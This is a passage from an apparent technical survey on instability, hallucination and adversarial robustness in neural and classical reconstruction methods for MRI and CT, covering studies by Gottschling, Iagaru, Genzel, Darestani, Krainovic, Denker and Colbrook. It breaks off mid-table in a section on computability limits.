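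In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) looked for such pairs in a real training set of more than 16,500 brain slices from fastMRI, with scans simulated at eight times the normal speed. Even for the pairs with the closest measurements, a trained U-Net still reconstructed details that belonged to only one of the two images, so they concluded that the differences between the measurements were too large to count as noise. Low error on these training images therefore need not make a network extremely unstable. The more worrying pairs are a training image and the same image with a small lesion added, because a hospital needs both reconstructed correctly even if only one was in the training set.

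The theorem also covers a method that reconstructs x well but returns something very different for a neighbouring image x′. This case nearly restates instability, since it assumes that similar measurements lead to different outputs. The case of two accurate reconstructions is more informative because it derives instability from accuracy, which seems desirable.

Gottschling and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with three networks of the same design, trained to reconstruct images of ellipses from about 17% of k-space. One was trained on noiseless measurements, and the other two with weak and strong jittering, which adds random noise to the measurements during training. The researchers then attacked each network on ten images, with perturbations of up to 8% of the image's norm. The network trained without noise was the most accurate and the least stable. The one trained with strong jittering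 was the most stable, but it failed to reproduce the letters "SIAM" inserted into a test image. The one trained with weak jittering reproduced the letters and was more stable than the network trained without noise, with little loss of accuracy.

### A stable method can still invent details

Hallucination doesn't require instability. Let h be a detail with faint measurements, ‖Ah‖ ≤ δ, such as a lesion that the scanner barely registers. Suppose that f has Lipschitz constant L and reconstructs x + h, the image with the detail, to within δ. Now scan the object x, which lacks the detail, with noise no larger than δ. These measurements differ from those of x + h by at most 2δ, so the output differs by at most 2Lδ from the reconstruction of x + h. The method therefore returns an image within

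(1 + 2L)δ

of x + h, although the object was x. If L is moderate and δ is small compared with the detail, the false detail appears almost in full. Gottschling and colleagues describe this as detail transfer.

The two-pixel scanner shows how stable such a method can be. The map f(y) = (y − 0.01, 1) has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and reconstructs (1, 1) perfectly. But for the image (1, 0), whose measurement is 1, it returns (0.99, 1), so the second pixel is white when it should be black. A little noise in the measurement barely changes this output, so an attack that searches for large output changes would not detect the error.

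To show detail transfer in a trained network, Gottschling and colleagues drew a thumb and a Mickey Mouse figure into a brain scan. They chose the mouse to lie in the kernel, while the thumb clearly affected the measurements. They trained a U-Net to reconstruct this picture and 1,200 ordinary brain images from 20% of k-space, then gave it measurements of the same brain without the mouse, once with the thumb and once without. The network added the mouse both times but did not add the thumb when it was missing. In a similar CT experiment with 50 angles, a network inserted the letters "SIAM" into a scan that did not contain them, because its training set included the same scan with the letters.

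These examples prove that the mechanism works, but the researchers designed the details to be hidden. The experiments don't show how many real lesions are nearly invisible in this way.

Gottschling and colleagues also prove that, for any method that is accurate on a finite set of images, infinitely many larger collections contain that set and cause the method to hallucinate on nearly all the new members. In the proof, they build each collection to suit the method by adding almost invisible details to one of the original images. Good results on a training and test set therefore cannot rule out hallucinations on other images of interest. But the theorem doesn't establish that images of human brains form one of these unfavourable collections. It also includes an algorithm that avoids the hallucinations when given information about how the collection was built, so the original method fails because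 it lacks information about the images.

### What "not rare events" means

The stability theorem gives one damaging perturbation of the measurements, e = Ax′ − Ax. Gottschling and colleagues then prove in three steps that random noise can cause the same damage.

1. Adding e to the measurements of x changes the reconstruction by more than ‖x − x′‖ − 2δ.
2. If f is continuous, slightly different perturbations have slightly different effects. All perturbations in some ball around e therefore change the reconstruction by at least that amount.
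3. Gaussian noise has a positive probability density everywhere, so it lands in the ball with a probability greater than zero.

The same holds for any other noise with a positive density everywhere, and for all images close enough to x. The noise can also cause a hallucination by making the false detail appear.

The claim that the probability is "greater than zero" is very weak. By the same reasoning, Gaussian noise has a positive probability of turning the measurements of a knee into those of a brain. The theorem's heading is suitably cautious, with its phrase "not necessarily rare events" for instabilities, but the discussion after it omits "necessarily".

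The stronger half of the theorem is that, for any probability below 1, such as 99%, some Gaussian noise with a small mean causes the damage with at least that probability. The proof centres the noise on the damaging perturbation e and makes its spread as small as necessary, so the noise is e plus a slight random variation. But the usual model of scanner noise has a mean of zero, and there is no reason to expect a scanner to produce a systematic error that matches a network's weakness. Gottschling and colleagues note that the theorem does not indicate how large the spread can be.

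How often zero-mean noise causes a failure depends on the noise's strength and on the shape of the region of damaging perturbations. If a scanner's reconstruction fails once a perturbation of the measurements crosses a flat boundary at distance r, then noise with standard deviation s in each measurement causes a failure with probability Φ(−r/s), as with classifiers.

| Noise in each measurement, s | Typical length of the whole noise vector | Probability of failure |
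|---|---|---|
| r/10 | r | 8 in 10²⁴ |
| r/4 | 2.5r | 3 in 100,000 |
| r/2 | 5r | 2.3% |
| r | 10r | 16% |

All four probabilities are positive, which is consistent with the theorem. In the top row, where the noise has the same length as the shortest damaging perturbation, failures are so unlikely that no hospital would ever see one, while in the bottom row one scan in six fails.

The theorem guarantees only that a ball of damaging perturbations exists, and random noise can miss it as easily as it missed the ball of mislabelled images near a photograph. In 100 dimensions, if the ball's radius is half the distance to its centre, fewer than 1 in 10³⁰ of all directions lead to it. Zero-mean Gaussian noise with the same variance in every measurement lands in the ball even less often, whatever that variance is.

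Another theorem covers scanners that, like an idealised MRI scanner, record a selection of the coefficients of a length-preserving transform. It assumes that the method fails throughout a ball of a given size and gives a lower limit on the probability that noise lands there. Gottschling and colleagues prove that the noise strength at which this limit is highest shrinks to zero as the number of measurements grows. The limit itself can be tiny, as the calculation with 100 dimensions shows, so this result does not establish that weak noise becomes dangerous in large scans. They prove that the probability of failure approaches 1 only if the mean of the noise lies inside the ball.

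### Random draws on two MRI networks

Experiments can show what the theorems leave open. In the January 2020 preprint, Gottschling and colleagues tested Deep MRI, one of the six networks in the earlier stability test, on a heart scan. They took 100 draws of Gaussian noise, added each one separately to the image, reconstructed the image from the resulting measurements, and picked by eye the draw that caused the largest artefact. They repeated the experiment with 20 new draws and with a single one. In the reconstructions they display, the network introduces a false dark area.

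Choosing the worst of many draws makes failures look more common than they are. An artefact that appears in 1% of scans has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 draws, and one that appears in 3% of scans has a 95% chance. The picture from the single draw is better evidence because it was not selected from many. An event with a probability below 5% would be unlikely to appear on the first attempt, so if the dark area in that picture is a false detail, noise of that strength probably causes it quite often for this image and network. But this is only one image, and it was judged by eye, without a threshold for what counts as a failure.

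In one of the later version's two demonstrations, zero-mean Gaussian noise made a feature of a heart scan disappear from Deep MRI's reconstruction at 33% sampling. Gottschling and colleagues consider this kind of failure especially harmful because the image still looks realistic. Their account doesn't include the strength of the noise or the number of draws.

The second demonstration used AUTOMAP at 60% sampling. The researchers computed three worst-case perturbations for one image, added zero-mean Gaussian noise to each, and applied the results to a different image. The reconstructions had severe artefacts that a doctor would recognise as a fault. The researchers describe this as Gaussian noise with an "image independent mean" because the perturbations came from another image, but the mean still came from an attack on the same network. The experiment shows that an attack on AUTOMAP can carry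 over from one image to another, much like the universal perturbations of classifiers, but it provides little evidence about noise that no one has designed.

The Deep MRI result supports the claim by Colbrook, Antun and Hansen that random noise can trigger instability, but it doesn't show how often this happens. To estimate that, researchers would have to fix a realistic noise level, define a serious error in advance, and count such errors over many patients and random draws of the noise.

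### Artefacts in ordinary scans

Networks also produce false details without added noise. In the fastMRI project's 2019 and 2020 competitions, research groups reconstructed undersampled scans. According to Iagaru and colleagues, hallucinations appeared even among the highest-ranked entries in 2020. In an evaluation quoted by Gottschling and colleagues, the organisers called such features "not acceptable" and considered them especially problematic when they imitate normal structures that are missing or diseased in the patient.

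Gottschling and colleagues reproduced the problem with the challenge's baseline network, a variational network that reconstructs brain scans taken at eight times the normal speed. They added no noise to the measurements, yet the reconstructed image contained realistic structures that were absent from the fully sampled scan. They also point to false details in published images from XPDNet, which used scans taken at four times the normal speed.

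Other researchers later tested entries from the 2019 challenge under changed scanning conditions. Gottschling and colleagues report that stronger noise in these tests made the networks' images too smooth. Smoothing can hide a small lesion, but it differs from the wild changes that attacks cause. It resembles the grey compromise in the two-pixel example, where a method leaves out detail that it cannot recover reliably.

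A clinical study by Hakim, Rohner and colleagues gives figures for a product in medical use. They compared standard MRI scans of the brain with accelerated scans that used Deep Resolve Boost, a reconstruction method from Siemens Healthineers based on deep learning. Iagaru and colleagues quote these results for the accelerated scans:

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Good or fair image quality | 94.5% of cases |
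| Overall quality equal to or better than the standard scan | 95.7% of sequences |
| Artefacts more pronounced than in the standard scan | 27.3% of sequences |
| New artefacts | 84.8% of sequences |

A sequence here is one type of MRI recording, and an examination usually includes several. The new artefacts often appeared in the brainstem and deep grey matter, and the accelerated scans showed some regions less clearly, including the hippocampus and cerebellum. In two patients, bright areas in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other recordings from the same examinations showed no lesions there. An image can therefore look better overall and still contain a misleading detail, just as the quality scores in the attack experiments did not reveal a false line.

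Iagaru and colleagues cite the study as evidence that hallucinations are not rare. It is good evidence that artefacts are common with this method, but it can't show how many come from the network, because the accelerated scans used a different reconstruction method and also recorded less data than the standard ones. Missing data alone produce ghosts and blur with any method. The 84.8% figure also includes every sequence with a new artefact, however mild.

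A network can invent a false detail without being unstable. Researchers identify a hallucination by comparing the reconstruction with the true object, but to identify an instability they have to compare reconstructions from two nearly identical sets of measurements. Reconstructing the same scan several times with slightly different noise would help distinguish the two. The method is unstable at that scan if the false detail appears in only some of the reconstructions, but it may be stable and wrong if the detail appears in all of them, as in detail transfer. Neither the challenge findings nor the clinical figures include such a test, so they don't support the claim that ordinary noise triggers instabilities.

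### Conditions for a false detail

Detail transfer explains how a method can hallucinate. Iagaru and colleagues study when hallucination is unavoidable and how large the false detail can be. They consider a set M of realistic images, and allow any noise with a norm below ε. A reconstruction is consistent if a scan of it would match the actual measurements to within ε. Consistency is easy to check because the check requires only the measurements and a model of the scanner.

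A consistent method can hallucinate a detail h only if adding h to the true image x changes the measurements by at most 2ε, that is, ‖Ah‖ ≤ 2ε. This is because the actual measurements lie within ε of both Ax and A(x + h), so Ax and A(x + h) are at most 2ε apart.

Their main theorem gives conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. In their definition, a method hallucinates a detail of size s if, for a chosen set of noise vectors, it always returns an image within s of the false image and at least s away from the true one. It must also return the false image exactly for at least one of those noise vectors. Suppose that the method is consistent, that its outputs are realistic, and that s is at most half the norm of the detail. Then it hallucinates the detail on x exactly when it is too accurate on the false image, meaning that

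- it reconstructs x + h perfectly from some noisy measurements of x + h,
- its error on x + h is at most s for all the noisy measurements that could also have come from x with the chosen noise.

The conditions describe the same measurements with the other image as the reference. This lets a researcher test the method on x + h, a known image, without knowing the patient's true image. The test still requires a plausible alternative x to compare with x + h.

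Iagaru and colleagues bound the size of false details using the feasible set of a measurement y, which contains every image in M that could have produced y with the permitted noise. The set's diameter D is the largest distance between two of its members. Any image a method returns is at least D/2 from one of the two most distant members, so the error is at least D/2 for at least one possible true image. If the returned image is realistic and consistent with y, it is also in the feasible set, so its error is at most D.

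In the two-pixel example, suppose we know that the first pixel is 1 and the second lies between 0 and 1. The scanner reads 1.005. If the noise can reach almost 0.006, every value of the second pixel is possible, so D = 1 and any method may be wrong by 0.5. If the noise stays below 0.001, the second pixel must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so D = 0.2 and the best method is never wrong by more than 0.1. A better scanner would therefore improve the result in the noisier case, but a better network would not.

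From these limits, Iagaru and colleagues derive a theorem titled "Transfer of Small Details is Inevitable". Any method with realistic outputs hallucinates some detail of every size below D/2 if it is consistent and its possible outputs for the measurement are close together, or if its output barely changes with the noise. Since jittering makes a method more stable, they conclude that it does not protect against hallucination. The theorem does not apply to a method that returns a blurred average, which is not a realistic image, or a range of different images that shows the doctor what remains uncertain.

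### Estimating the limits from data

The algorithm of Iagaru and colleagues estimates the diameter D from a collection of images. It simulates a scan of each image, keeps the images whose simulated measurements lie within ε of the actual ones, and reports the largest distance between any two of them. A finite collection may lack the most extreme images, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. It approaches the true value as the collection grows, if the sampling covers all of M.

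They first tested the theory by reducing MNIST digits to 12 by 12 pixels and training networks to restore them. The network trained without noise restored the first 100 test digits almost perfectly. With noise, the networks turned some digits into others, more often at the higher noise level. No two digits in the collection had the same reduced version, so D was zero without noise. But some reduced digits were only 0.2 to 0.4 apart in the Euclidean norm. By the kernel inequality, a network that restores such a pair almost perfectly has to respond strongly to that small difference, so its success on noiseless digits doesn't show that it is stable.

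For brain MRI, the search found no usable pairs in the fastMRI collection, so Iagaru and colleagues constructed pairs by hand. They cut a detail from one scan, removed the part of it that the scanner would record, and blended the rest into another scan. If the result looks realistic, no one can tell from the measurements whether the detail is there. For scans run at eight times the normal speed, they could add or remove blood vessels, replace the central ventricle, and insert a pineal cyst. The U-Net's reconstructions showed none of these changes. A larger mass lost its original appearance when they removed the recorded part, so the measurements contained evidence of it.

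This is stronger evidence about real anatomy than the Mickey Mouse figure, although the altered scans are still artificial and the researchers judged their realism themselves. It suggests that very fast scans can lose medically relevant details before a network processes the data.

They also repeated one of these reconstructions with weak random noise. All 11 U-Net outputs omitted the inserted detail, and they differed from one another by only about 1% of the detail's size. Because the omission was stable for this scan, an attack search or a random-noise test that measured only changes in the output would have missed it.

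To compare errors with the theoretical lower limit, D/2, the researchers swapped the ventricle in 2,000 scans and kept the 1,686 pairs that met their criteria for similar measurements and consistent reconstructions. The larger of the U-Net's two errors on each pair was usually above D/2 but of the same order of magnitude, and the network typically returned a ventricle that matched neither image. For a second test, on sharpening satellite images, they cut 179 images into more than 160,000 small patches, which produced many pairs with similar low-resolution versions. Here the errors were close to D/2, apparently because the network output values near the middle of the feasible set, which left the image blurred.

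Reducing D requires more measurements, less noise, or reliable knowledge that rules out some candidate images. Training a network longer on the same kind of scan provides none of these.

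## Whether classical reconstruction methods are more stable

Antun and colleagues tested sparse regularisation only with perturbations designed for neural networks, so their results do not show how stable it is against perturbations designed for it. Two later studies tested classical methods with perturbations designed for those methods and found them about as sensitive as networks.

### How to attack an optimisation

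One classical method is total variation (TV) minimisation, a form of sparse regularisation. The total variation of an image, written ‖∇x‖₁, is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The row (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8) has a total variation of 0.6, and the more speckled row (0.3, 0.1, 0.9, 0.7) has 1.2. Given measurements y and a noise level η, the method returns the image x that minimises

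‖∇x‖₁ subject to ‖Ax − y‖ ≤ η.

This favours images made of uniform regions with sharp edges, which real tissue resembles only roughly.

An attacker needs to know how each measurement affects the reconstructed image. Back-propagation computes this for a network, but TV minimisation has no explicit formula to differentiate. Instead, a computer finds the image by repeating a simple calculation, often thousands of times. In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) treated these repetitions as the layers of one very long network, a technique called unrolling, and back-propagated through them. Because the full chain takes too much memory and lets errors build up, they shortened it and started it from values computed in advance.

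Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, avoided unrolling. Their classical method looks for an image with few large wavelet coefficients, and their attack runs the reconstruction and the search for a perturbation z together. It lowers

½‖Ax − (Ax* + z)‖² + λ‖Hx‖₁ − β‖x − x*‖²

by adjusting both x and z, where x* is the true image, H is the wavelet transform, and z may not exceed a set size. The first two terms reconstruct an image from the perturbed measurements, and the third rewards images far from the true one. Darestani and colleagues then discard the image, keep z, and run an ordinary reconstruction on Ax* + z to measure the damage.

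Both attacks are approximate, so the true worst case for a classical method may be more severe than either study found.

### Networks and total variation under equal attacks

Genzel and colleagues trained more than 25 networks. The designs range from UNet, which cleans up a rough image in a single pass, to ItNet, which alternates between a U-Net and a correction that moves the image closer to the measurements. Others, such as TiraFL, also learn how to produce the rough image.

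They tested the networks on three kinds of problem:

- **Random measurements.** Each measurement is a randomly weighted sum of all the values. The objects were piecewise constant signals (100 measurements of 256 values) and MNIST digits (300 measurements of 784 pixels).
- **Synthetic ellipses.** The images had 256 by 256 pixels, and the simulated scans were either MRI with 40 radial lines of k-space or CT with 60 angles.
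- **Real knee images from fastMRI.** The simulated scan recorded about 17% of k-space along 50 radial lines.

For each method and image, the attack searched for the perturbation of a given Euclidean norm that caused the largest reconstruction error. It started from several random points and kept the worst result. The researchers tuned TV minimisation to each noise level, whereas each network used the same weights for all levels.

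The table gives the average reconstruction error as a percentage of the image's norm. The three figures in each cell are for no noise, Gaussian noise and an attack. The first column gives the size of the noise and the attack as a percentage of the measurements' norm.

| Problem and size of perturbation | TV | UNet | ItNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise constant signals, 6% | 0.0 / 9.7 / 17.2 | 2.5 / 7.7 / 18.3 | 0.5 / 5.3 / 16.4 |
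| MNIST digits, 10% | 15.3 / 34.2 / 50.9 | 9.8 / 12.4 / 25.1 | 2.5 / 7.3 / 18.1 |
| Ellipses, MRI, 8% | 0.4 / 5.5 / 20.7 | 2.9 / 3.7 / 20.4 | 1.5 / 2.5 / 19.0 |
| Knee images, 2.5% | 8.4 / 8.7 / 13.0 | 8.2 / 8.3 / 9.8 | 7.1 / 7.2 / 9.2 |

Under adversarial attack, the networks did about as well as TV minimisation on the signals and ellipses, and better on the digits and knees. TV minimisation had the lowest error when there was little or no noise and the object was well suited to the method. For example, it recovered the piecewise constant signals exactly from noiseless measurements, as theory predicts.

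Attacks did far more harm than Gaussian noise to every method, so the difference between worst-case and random perturbations is not unique to networks. On the knee images, Gaussian noise of 2.5% raised UNet's error by only about 0.1 percentage points, while an attack of the same size raised it by 1.7 points. For TV minimisation, the increases were 0.3 and 4.6 points. These averages are evidence against the idea that ordinary noise often destabilises such networks, although a few images could still contain a small false detail that barely affects the average.

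### What the damage looks like

Reconstructions with similar errors can look very different. Attacks on TV minimisation blurred fine detail, turned smooth shading into steps and added isolated bright points. The networks' images stayed sharp, but at the highest attack level they contained false ellipses. In the knee images, strong attacks added thin structures resembling blood vessels to the fat around the joint but left the central region, which matters most to doctors, largely intact.

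Genzel and colleagues attribute the false ellipses to the perturbed measurements rather than to the network inventing details. When they applied TV minimisation to the measurements perturbed for ItNet, the same ellipses appeared. The attack had in effect added the signal of real ellipses to the data, so any method that fits the data should show them. Perturbations made for TV minimisation did not have a comparable effect on the networks.

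The sampling pattern also affects stability. Genzel and colleagues repeated the knee experiment with the standard fastMRI pattern, which leaves out whole vertical lines of k-space. Although this pattern records more data, about 23% instead of 17%, both TV minimisation and a network produced line-shaped artefacts under attack. This part of the instability comes from the scan, because the pattern leaves some vertical features of the image closer to the kernel of A, so small changes in the measurements can alter them.

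A stable reconstruction also does not protect a classifier that later uses the image. Genzel and colleagues reconstructed MNIST digits and classified them with a network. Strong enough attacks reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero with every reconstruction method they tried, although people could still read the reconstructed digits in their examples.

### Four methods on the same scans

Darestani and colleagues compared two trained networks, U-Net and VarNet, with wavelet-based sparse regularisation and an untrained network called ConvDecoder. ConvDecoder starts with random weights and adjusts them separately for each scan until its output matches the measurements. It uses no data from other patients, but its structure favours natural-looking images.

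The test used ten multi-coil knee scans from fastMRI at four times the normal speed. The researchers computed perturbations for each method, with norms of up to 8% of the measurements' norm, and then applied every perturbation to all four methods. An attack on U-Net had a relatively mild effect on sparse regularisation, which agrees with Antun and colleagues' results. But an attack on sparse regularisation damaged that method badly and U-Net only mildly. Changing the representation from wavelets to Fourier or cosine coefficients made little difference.

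The curves suggest that ConvDecoder was slightly more robust than U-Net and sparse regularisation, and VarNet slightly less robust. Darestani and colleagues warn against reading the curves as a ranking because the search may have come closer to the worst case for some methods than for others.

They also tested how the methods cope with unfamiliar data. Networks might be expected to suffer more than classical methods, which depend on earlier scans only through a few settings such as λ. In fact all four lost similar amounts of accuracy in each of three tests:

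- **Another collection of knee scans.** The methods, trained or tuned on fastMRI, reconstructed 18 knee volumes from Stanford with thinner slices and more noise.
- **Another part of the body.** Methods prepared on knees reconstructed brains, and the reverse.
- **Difficult images.** The researchers picked the 100 knee images, out of 995, that a fifth reconstruction method handled worst.

In the first and third tests, part of the common loss must be because the images were harder to reconstruct. The second test is more informative because it uses the same test images to compare methods prepared on knees with methods prepared on brains. Even so, an average can hide differences in the type of error. On some brain images, both trained networks left ghosts that they had not learned to remove. Sparse regularisation leaves such ghosts at any setting, while ConvDecoder was steadier.

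Darestani and colleagues tested how well each method preserved small details, using 22 knee images in which experts had marked signs of disease and measuring error only in the marked regions. VarNet did best, followed by U-Net, ConvDecoder and sparse regularisation. This was the same order as for overall image quality, so the more accurate methods also preserved small details better in these scans. However, 22 images is a small sample, and pixel error is only a rough guide to what a radiologist would notice.

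### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree about the stability of classical methods mostly because only some of them attack each method with perturbations designed for it. Perturbations designed for networks had no visible effect on sparse regularisation in the test by Antun and colleagues, and a relatively mild effect in the test by Darestani and colleagues. But Genzel and colleagues found that the false ellipses from an attack on ItNet also appeared in the TV image. Even a classical method that withstands these perturbations may be vulnerable to an attack designed for it, as Darestani, Genzel, Zhang and their colleagues found.

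The networks also behaved differently in the two studies. Antun and colleagues reported severe artefacts, while Genzel and colleagues found their own networks "remarkably" robust to random noise and no worse than TV minimisation under attack. The designs were similar, as ItNet resembles Deep MRI and UNet is close to the CT networks in the earlier test. Genzel and colleagues suspect that training explains the difference, because they added noise to the measurements and the earlier networks seem to have been trained without it. This explanation doesn't fit AUTOMAP, which was unstable despite training on noisy measurements. Genzel and colleagues don't claim that every network is stable.

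The studies also judged damage differently. Antun and colleagues showed images and described the artefacts, whereas the later studies mainly compared average scores. A blurred knee image can have a higher average error than a sharp one with a false blood vessel, but the false vessel may be more likely to mislead a doctor.

Some of the apparent contradiction comes from the word "robust", because TV minimisation can be provably stable and still have much larger errors under attack than under random noise. For suitable objects and measurements, its error is provably at most Cη, where η is the size of the noise and C is a constant, so the damage from an attack is at most proportional to the attack's size. In the tests on piecewise constant signals, attacks of 0.5%, 1% and 2% caused errors of 1.7%, 3.4% and 6.6%, about 3.3 times the perturbation.

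Gottschling and colleagues, who trace instability to the kernel, accept that classical methods can also be unstable, "albeit arguably" less dramatically. Their inequality about images with similar measurements applies to any method, including classical ones. The equal attacks did not show that classical methods were more stable than the networks Genzel and colleagues trained, although they may be more stable than networks trained without noise.

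In February 2026, Buğday and colleagues wrote that the literature as a whole seems to support the view that classical methods are stable and networks are not, but that researchers do not seem to have reached consensus. This was in a short review of related work, and they attacked only networks in their own experiments.

### What noise in training achieves

Genzel and colleagues tested jittering by training ItNet on digits with and without added noise. The version trained without noise was accurate on clean measurements, but its error rose sharply when the attack reached about 15% of the measurements' norm. In CT, a UNet trained without noise amplified faint streaks that the version trained with noise handled much better.

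Noiseless training has been compared to an "inverse crime", which means testing a reconstruction method on simulated data that fit its assumptions too closely. Training on real scans can have the same problem. Researchers often compute the target image from a full scan and delete part of that scan to create the network's input. The input and the target then contain the same noise, so training does not teach the network to suppress it.

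Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, worked out when jittering gives the best possible protection. They began with denoising, where the measurements are the signal itself plus noise and the signal lies in a known subspace. Let the signal's average squared norm be 1, let s² be that of the noise within the subspace, and let an attacker add a perturbation of norm up to ε. In high dimensions, the best symmetric linear method projects the data onto the subspace and multiplies the result by

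α = (1 − εs/√(1 + s² − ε²)) / (1 + s²), for ε < 1.

Without an attacker, α is 1/(1 + s²), which shrinks the data slightly because they contain noise. With an attacker, the best α is smaller. Jittering also lowers the best factor, to 1/(1 + s² + w²), by adding training noise with average squared norm w² within the subspace. For every ε below 1, some w gives exactly the α in the formula. For example, when s = 0.4 and ε = 0.3, α is 0.76 and w² is about 0.15.

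The protection reduces accuracy on data without an attack. For s = 0.4, the formula gives these average squared errors:

| Attack size ε | Factor α | Error without attack | Error under attack | Error under attack, ordinary method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.150 | 0.379 | 0.397 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.200 | 0.682 | 0.790 |

Preparing for an attack of 0.6 lowers the worst-case error by 14% but raises the ordinary error by 45%. No other symmetric linear method has a lower worst-case error, so the modest gain reflects the difficulty of the problem.

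Jittering is not always the best choice for other inverse problems. In deblurring, for instance, the measurements record some components of the image strongly and others weakly. An attacker can concentrate on the components that the reconstruction amplifies most, while jittering adds equal noise to every measurement. Krainovic and colleagues conjectured but did not prove a formula for the best linear method in such cases, and jittering was slightly worse than that method in their simulation.

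Their experiments with U-Nets gave similar results. For removing noise from photographs, jittering protected the network as well as adversarial training did. For deblurring and for single-coil knee MRI at four times the normal speed, it helped but did not match adversarial training. Jittering takes about as much computation as ordinary training and far less than adversarial training. When they trained for larger perturbations, jittering tended to produce smoother images than adversarial training, especially in deblurring. Smoothing can remove small details, as in the jittering experiment by Gottschling and colleagues.

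The level of noise added during training, known as jittering, has to suit the expected attack. Krainovic and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from Gandikota and colleagues, who found that a deblurring network trained with a fixed level of jittering was still sensitive to attacks bounded in the ℓ∞ norm.

### Diffusion models

More recent reconstruction methods use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic images by removing the noise step by step. To reconstruct a scan, these methods also steer the steps towards images that fit the measurements. The same model can therefore be used with different scanners without retraining, but what counts as a realistic image depends on its training data.

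*A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems* (Denker, Hertrich and Neumayer, 2026) compares such methods with total variation (TV) minimisation on CT scans of walnuts. The comparison includes PnP-Flow, which is closely related to diffusion methods, and two learned regularisers, which keep the classical optimisation but replace TV with a penalty learned from images.

Denker and colleagues first reduced the noise towards zero in scans with 128 angles, which contain nearly all the information needed. A stable method should then approach the true image. TV minimisation, both learned regularisers and PnP-Flow did so. The diffusion method DiffPIR came close, but RED-diff performed poorly and DPS did not improve. Denker and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the way RED-diff and DPS enforce agreement with the measurements. As the noise shrank, the mismatch between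 the DPS images and the data grew relative to the noise.

In the second test, Denker and colleagues retrained the methods on CT images of human organs, on synthetic ellipses, or on photographs of celebrities' faces, and again reconstructed walnuts. DPS, RED-diff and PnP-Flow did worse than TV minimisation in every case. DiffPIR failed after training on organs or ellipses but beat TV minimisation after training on faces. Only the smallest learned regulariser, with about 10,000 parameters, had a better PSNR than TV minimisation after all three kinds of training. The diffusion models had about 80 million parameters, and Denker and colleagues suspect that this capacity makes them too dependent on their training images.

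These results look worse for learned methods than those of Darestani and colleagues, who found similar losses for trained and classical methods. The shift from faces or ellipses to walnuts is much larger than the shift between two collections of knee scans, and the models also differ.

From only 16 angles, the diffusion method DiffPIR reached a PSNR of 27.7 decibels, compared with 23.2 for TV minimisation and 29.6 for the larger learned regulariser. DiffPIR's images fitted the measurements but contained realistic structures that the walnut did not have. The learned regulariser tended to blur details that the measurements did not determine, which Denker and colleagues consider safer because a reader can see that something is missing.

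The main experiments in this benchmark used random noise and unfamiliar data, so they do not measure worst-case stability. In 2020, Genzel and colleagues expected methods based on generative models to be about as robust as their own networks, because such methods rely more on an explicit model of the scanner. RED-diff and DPS also use a scanner model, but their reconstructions did not approach the true image even as random noise vanished.

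## Stable networks that no algorithm can compute

The universal approximation theorem guarantees that a stable problem has a stable and accurate network, but it doesn't show how to find one. In *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen prove that for some problems no algorithm can find such a network. In a later talk on this work, *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, Colbrook separates three possible obstacles: no suitable network exists, one exists but no algorithm can compute it, or an algorithm can compute it but needs too much data to be practical.

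### What the algorithm has to compute

The theorems concern sparse regularisation. Given a matrix A with fewer rows than columns and a measurement y, the task is to solve one of three problems:

- minimise ‖x‖₁ subject to ‖Ax − y‖ ≤ η,
- minimise λ‖x‖₁ + ‖Ax − y‖²,
- minimise λ‖x‖₁ + ‖Ax − y‖.

All three favour an x with few non-zero entries. Colbrook chose them because they are well understood and widely used, and because an impossibility result is stronger when it holds for problems simpler than the general inverse problem.

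The algorithm receives only approximations of A and y. Computers store even 1/3 as a binary approximation, and the matrices for Fourier and cosine transforms contain irrational numbers. The algorithm can obtain approximations within 2⁻ⁿ of the true values for any n, but only finitely many of them. The training set consists of these approximations for a finite list of measurements. The algorithm must use the training set to build a network φ whose output φ(y) is close to a true minimiser.

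Theorem 1 guarantees that a suitable network exists for every A and every such list. Theorem 2 concerns finding it. Choose any whole number K of at least 3 and any whole number L, and let "K digits" mean an error of at most 10⁻ᴷ. There is then a class of problems, with condition numbers of at most 1, for which three statements hold at once:

- No algorithm produces a network with K correct digits for every problem in the class. A randomised algorithm can't do so with a probability above 1/2.
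- Some algorithm achieves K − 1 digits, but no fixed amount of training data is enough for it.
- Some algorithm achieves K − 2 digits with only L training data, and L can be 1.

The middle statement also covers randomised algorithms. For any limit on the data, there is a training set on which the algorithm either fails to reach K − 1 correct digits or exceeds the limit, with probability arbitrarily close to 1 − 1/(N + 1 − m), where N is the number of unknowns and m the number of measurements. With 65,536 unknowns and 16,384 measurements, this expression is more than 99.99%.

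The barrier remains regardless of architecture or computing power. Colbrook and colleagues show that it would hold even for a machine that could solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program ever stops. Turing proved that no ordinary computer can do this.

### A tie between two solutions

A problem with two unknowns shows how the three statements can hold together. Take the last of the three minimisation problems with λ = 1/2, a positive measurement y, and A = (1, 1 + t), where t is a tiny number. A mismatch of 1 costs 1, but removing it costs only about 1/2, so the solution fits the measurement exactly. The cheapest exact fit uses only the unknown with the larger weight:

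- if t is positive, the solution is (0, y/(1 + t)),
- if t is negative, it is (y, 0),
- if t is zero, both are solutions, and so is every point on the line between them.

For each t there is a very simple network that is accurate and stable. If t is positive, for example, φ(y) = (0, y/(1 + t)) is a single linear layer with a Lipschitz constant below 1. The difficulty is knowing which network to choose.

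If t is zero, the algorithm must stop after finitely many readings, and a slightly positive or slightly negative t could have produced the same readings. The correct answers in those two cases are about 1.4y apart, so no answer can be close to both. The best compromise, (y/2, y/2), is off by about 0.71y in either case. Choosing at random doesn't help much, because the algorithm will give at least one of the two answers no more than half the time, and that answer is correct for some t.

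If the class excludes t = 0, the algorithm can keep reading until the sign of t is clear. That always happens eventually, but no fixed number of readings is enough for every t. The table combines the two situations for K = 3.

| Measurement | Allowed values of t | Error up to 0.001 | Error up to 0.01 | Error up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
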